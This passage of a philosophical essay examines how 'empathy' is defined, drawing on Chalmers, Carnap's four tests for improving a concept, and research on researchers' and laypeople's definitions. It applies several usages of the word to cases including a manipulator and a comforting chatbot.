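Chalmers also thinks some verbal disputes are important. Whether a law has been broken can depend on what counts as murder, and a community that calls an act "torture" will treat it differently from one that doesn't. Suppose a care home promises its residents an empathetic companion and gives them a chatbot. A resident's daughter and the manager might agree about what the chatbot does and still disagree about whether the home has kept its promise. The moral restriction is a proposal about how to use a word, but its defenders can say that the word matters in cases like this.

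### Doing without the word

Some researchers would rather not use the word at all. Hall and Schwartz reviewed 96 studies published in 2017 and found that researchers defined empathy in many ways and often measured it in a way that didn't match their definition. For many purposes, they recommend replacing "empathy" with a more specific label for whatever the study measures, because they often see "no added theoretical or empirical value" in the word. Few researchers seem to have given up the word. *Empatiens mange ansikter* (2023), a Norwegian article, reports that a database search found 1,644 articles from 2010 with "empathy" in the title and 7,487 from 2021.

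Jean Decety and Jason Cowell also prefer to name the components, such as sharing another person's emotion, taking their perspective and feeling concern for them. Decety can still call the whole ability empathy, as long as he reports his findings about the parts.

Steven Byrnes avoids the word for a different reason. He thinks nearly everything people say about empathy is about something other than what he wants to discuss. Suppose Alice steals his kettle and burns her fingers on it, and he is pleased. He would be just as pleased if she were alone and he never saw her again, so his pleasure depends on how he thinks she feels, not on how she behaves towards others. Byrnes thinks his mind briefly represents her pain much as it represents someone's pain when he feels sorry for them. Most people would refuse to call this empathy because it feels good to him, and he doesn't want to argue about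 it.

However, a reader who thinks of empathy as kind may also misunderstand Byrnes's own terms for this process, "empathetic simulation" and "a little glimpse of empathy". He could invent a new word, but then he would have to explain it to everyone.

Specific labels have a clear advantage in research. If a team writes that people with a certain injury scored lower on "choosing words for photographs of eyes", readers can judge whether this has anything to do with sharing feelings. If the team writes "empathy" instead, readers have to look up the test, which many won't do.

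Nobody can make everyone else stop using a word. Even if every psychologist gave up "empathy", companies could still use it to sell chatbots. *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter of Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language* (2018), finds Chalmers's method helpful but objects that it assumes we control what our words mean. It also objects that Chalmers has no theory of topics to explain when people who have changed their words are still talking about the same thing. Two people who agree to ban a word for an afternoon may not need that control or a theory of topics, but someone who wants to change how the public speaks does.

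### What other people mean by it

Hall, Schwartz and Duong (2020), in *How do laypeople define empathy?*, asked people who weren't researchers what they meant by the word. In the first of two studies, they looked for ten components in definitions that 99 participants wrote in their own words. Perspective-taking came up most often. Nobody mentioned personal distress, although it has its own scale on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index.

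The researchers also asked 191 people in the first study and 351 in the second how well each of a list of behaviours and tendencies matched their own definition of empathy. The items fell into four groups: responding to others with kindness, perceiving people accurately, taking their perspective, and becoming anxious in emotional situations. People were most likely to accept perspective-taking and kindness as empathy, and least likely to accept anxiety. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers add that a sizeable minority defined empathy as connecting or bonding with others, which researchers seldom do.

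People varied a great deal in what they counted as empathy. Those who counted perspective-taking usually counted accurate perception too, but other combinations were only weakly related. So laypeople, like researchers, do not share a single definition. The ratings may also reflect the choice of items, which came from researchers' own questionnaires. FORRT's replication database entry, *How do laypeople define empathy?*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by Blomster Lyshol and colleagues in 2025. The entry records the outcome as mixed, but the replicators consider it a successful partial replication.

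People may manage with such a loose word because the things it covers usually occur together in daily life. *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports that when people said they had empathized with someone, 75% of the time they had shared the person's emotion, taken their perspective and felt compassion. In 5% of cases, only one of the three occurred. Compassion was the most common, at 94%, and perspective-taking the least, at 85%. These are self-reports, and people may call a moment empathy only when it includes all three. Even then, a listener who hears "empathy" could usually expect all three.

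Compassion also matters when people describe someone's character. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports that people who agreed with the statement "I am an empathetic person" felt more compassion in everyday life than those who didn't, but about the same amount of personal distress. They also shared more emotions and took others' perspectives more, so the finding doesn't show that "empathetic" means compassionate, but it does support the worry that people who hear a machine called empathetic will expect it to care.

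Some researchers think the disagreement over definitions is exaggerated. Howick and Bennett-Weston (2025), in *An empathy definition at last*, describe a study of definitions of empathy in health care that found six themes, with no new ones appearing after 39 definitions. The themes were exploring the patient's situation, understanding it, checking that understanding with the patient, feeling something, taking helpful action and keeping professional boundaries. They blame the apparent disagreement on academics' need to publish and on what Freud called the narcissism of small differences. The study shows that the definitions share a set of ideas, but two definitions could include the same ideas and still differ on which are necessary.

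*To empathize with a group or an individual?* cites another apparent consensus, a review of reviews that found four overlapping aspects of empathy: understanding, feeling, sharing in another person's world, and keeping self and other distinct. The swindler who shares Ben's dismay and remembers that it is Ben's has all four. Howick and Bennett-Weston's summary of empathy in health care includes caring and helping, which the swindler lacks, and doesn't require a doctor to feel what the patient feels. So the swindler has empathy under only one of the two definitions that are meant to unite researchers.

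### Carnap's four tests

As Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, explains, Carnap thought that many disputes were verbal, including some about the relation between mind and body. But Carnap also thought that people could improve their concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he gave four tests for a concept that is to replace a vaguer one:

1. *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one.
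2. *Exactness*: clear rules say when it applies.
3. *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state many general truths.
4. *Simplicity*: it is as simple as the other tests allow.

Carnap's example is the word "fish", which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that excludes them, because they could make more generalizations about the animals that remained. Ishmael in *Moby-Dick* knows that whales have lungs and warm blood but still insists that they are fish. Chalmers treats Ishmael's disagreement with Linnaeus as broadly verbal, but Carnap could add that Linnaeus's usage is better for zoology.

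The table applies Carnap's tests to five ways of using "empathy". The scores for the moral restriction are based on the assumption that the morally important kind is concern combined with enough understanding to act on it well. All the scores are rough judgments, and someone else might reasonably give different ones in some cases.

| Usage | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
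| Broad (one thing with layers) | Fair: includes most of what people mean, but also catching a mood unawares | Poor: doesn't say which layer someone has | Fair: suggests common origins, but findings about one layer may not apply to another | Good: one word |
| Kinds | Good: allows for most everyday uses | Good if people always name the kind, poor if they don't | Good for each kind, poor for empathy in general | Poor: needs a list of definitions |
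| Narrow (Coplan's conditions) | Fair: perspective-taking is central for laypeople, but affective matching excludes many everyday cases | Fair: how close a match must be is unclear | Fair: about a single process, but perhaps a rare one | Fair: three conditions |
| Moral | Fair: kindness is central too, but some people mean only understanding | Fair: "enough" understanding is vague | Fair: concern helps to predict helping | Fair: two conditions |
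| No word | Poor: gives up the word people use | Good if the specific labels are clear | Good: findings are about specific states | Fair: several terms, but no theory of what unites them |

The choice of usage depends on how much weight each test gets. Carnap allowed a new concept to differ considerably from the old one if it was more fruitful, and he cared least about simplicity. By his standards, a researcher should probably name the specific state, and it matters less whether she calls it a kind of empathy. Someone writing for the public has more reason to care about similarity, because her readers will probably understand "empathy" as they always have, even if she defines it differently.

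Carnap's tests are for scientific concepts, and they don't cover the wrong conclusions people will draw when they hear a word. A definition can be exact and fruitful and still lead Ben to trust a swindler.

### Four cases

The next table therefore shows which usages apply the word to four cases, and what people might wrongly conclude when the word is applied or denied. The newborn is assumed to have caught the other baby's distress, the manipulator is assumed to be the swindler who shares Ben's dismay, and the chatbot is assumed to feel nothing. The table leaves out the no-word option because under that option nothing is called empathy.

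| Case | Empathy | Not empathy | Possible mistake if we call it empathy | Possible mistake if we say it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn crying at another's cry | Broad; kinds, if contagion is one of them | Narrow; moral | The newborn knows that another baby is upset, and minds | Other babies' distress doesn't affect newborns |
| A skilled manipulator | Broad; kinds; narrow | Moral | He wants what is good for Ben | He doesn't understand Ben |
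| A rat freeing a cagemate | Broad and kinds, if it caught the other's distress | Narrow and moral, on present evidence | It wanted the other rat to be better off | Rats don't mind when other rats suffer |
| A comforting chatbot | Kinds, if recognizing feelings is enough for cognitive empathy | Broad; narrow; moral | It feels something, or cares about the user | It can't tell how the user feels |

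The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whom Reiljan counts among the defenders of the kinds view, would probably call the newborn's response empathy, because he treats contagion as a primitive form of it. Saying "the newborn caught the other's distress" avoids both mistakes in the table and adds only a few words.

Unlike the first manipulator, one who read Ben's dismay accurately but felt nothing would fail Coplan's matching condition, and de Waal would say that his understanding was hardly empathy. The kinds view could still credit him with cognitive empathy. Ben would be in just as much danger from either man, so neither Coplan's usage nor de Waal's is much help in deciding whom to trust.

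The moral restriction gives Ben the right warning about both men, but it can mislead him in another way. If Ana says that the salesman has no empathy, Ben may expect a clumsy, insensitive person and be off his guard when the man understands him well. Someone who hears that a chatbot has no empathy might conclude that it can't detect loneliness, when a company could be using that ability to keep him subscribed. To prevent this, Ana would also have to say that the salesman is good at understanding people.

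The kinds view already requires Ana to say what the man can do, but the label "cognitive empathy" may not help, because Ben might remember only "empathy". If Ana avoids the word and says "he reads people very well", Ben could still take it as a compliment. Ben is least likely to misunderstand if she says that the man knows how Ben feels but doesn't care what happens to him.
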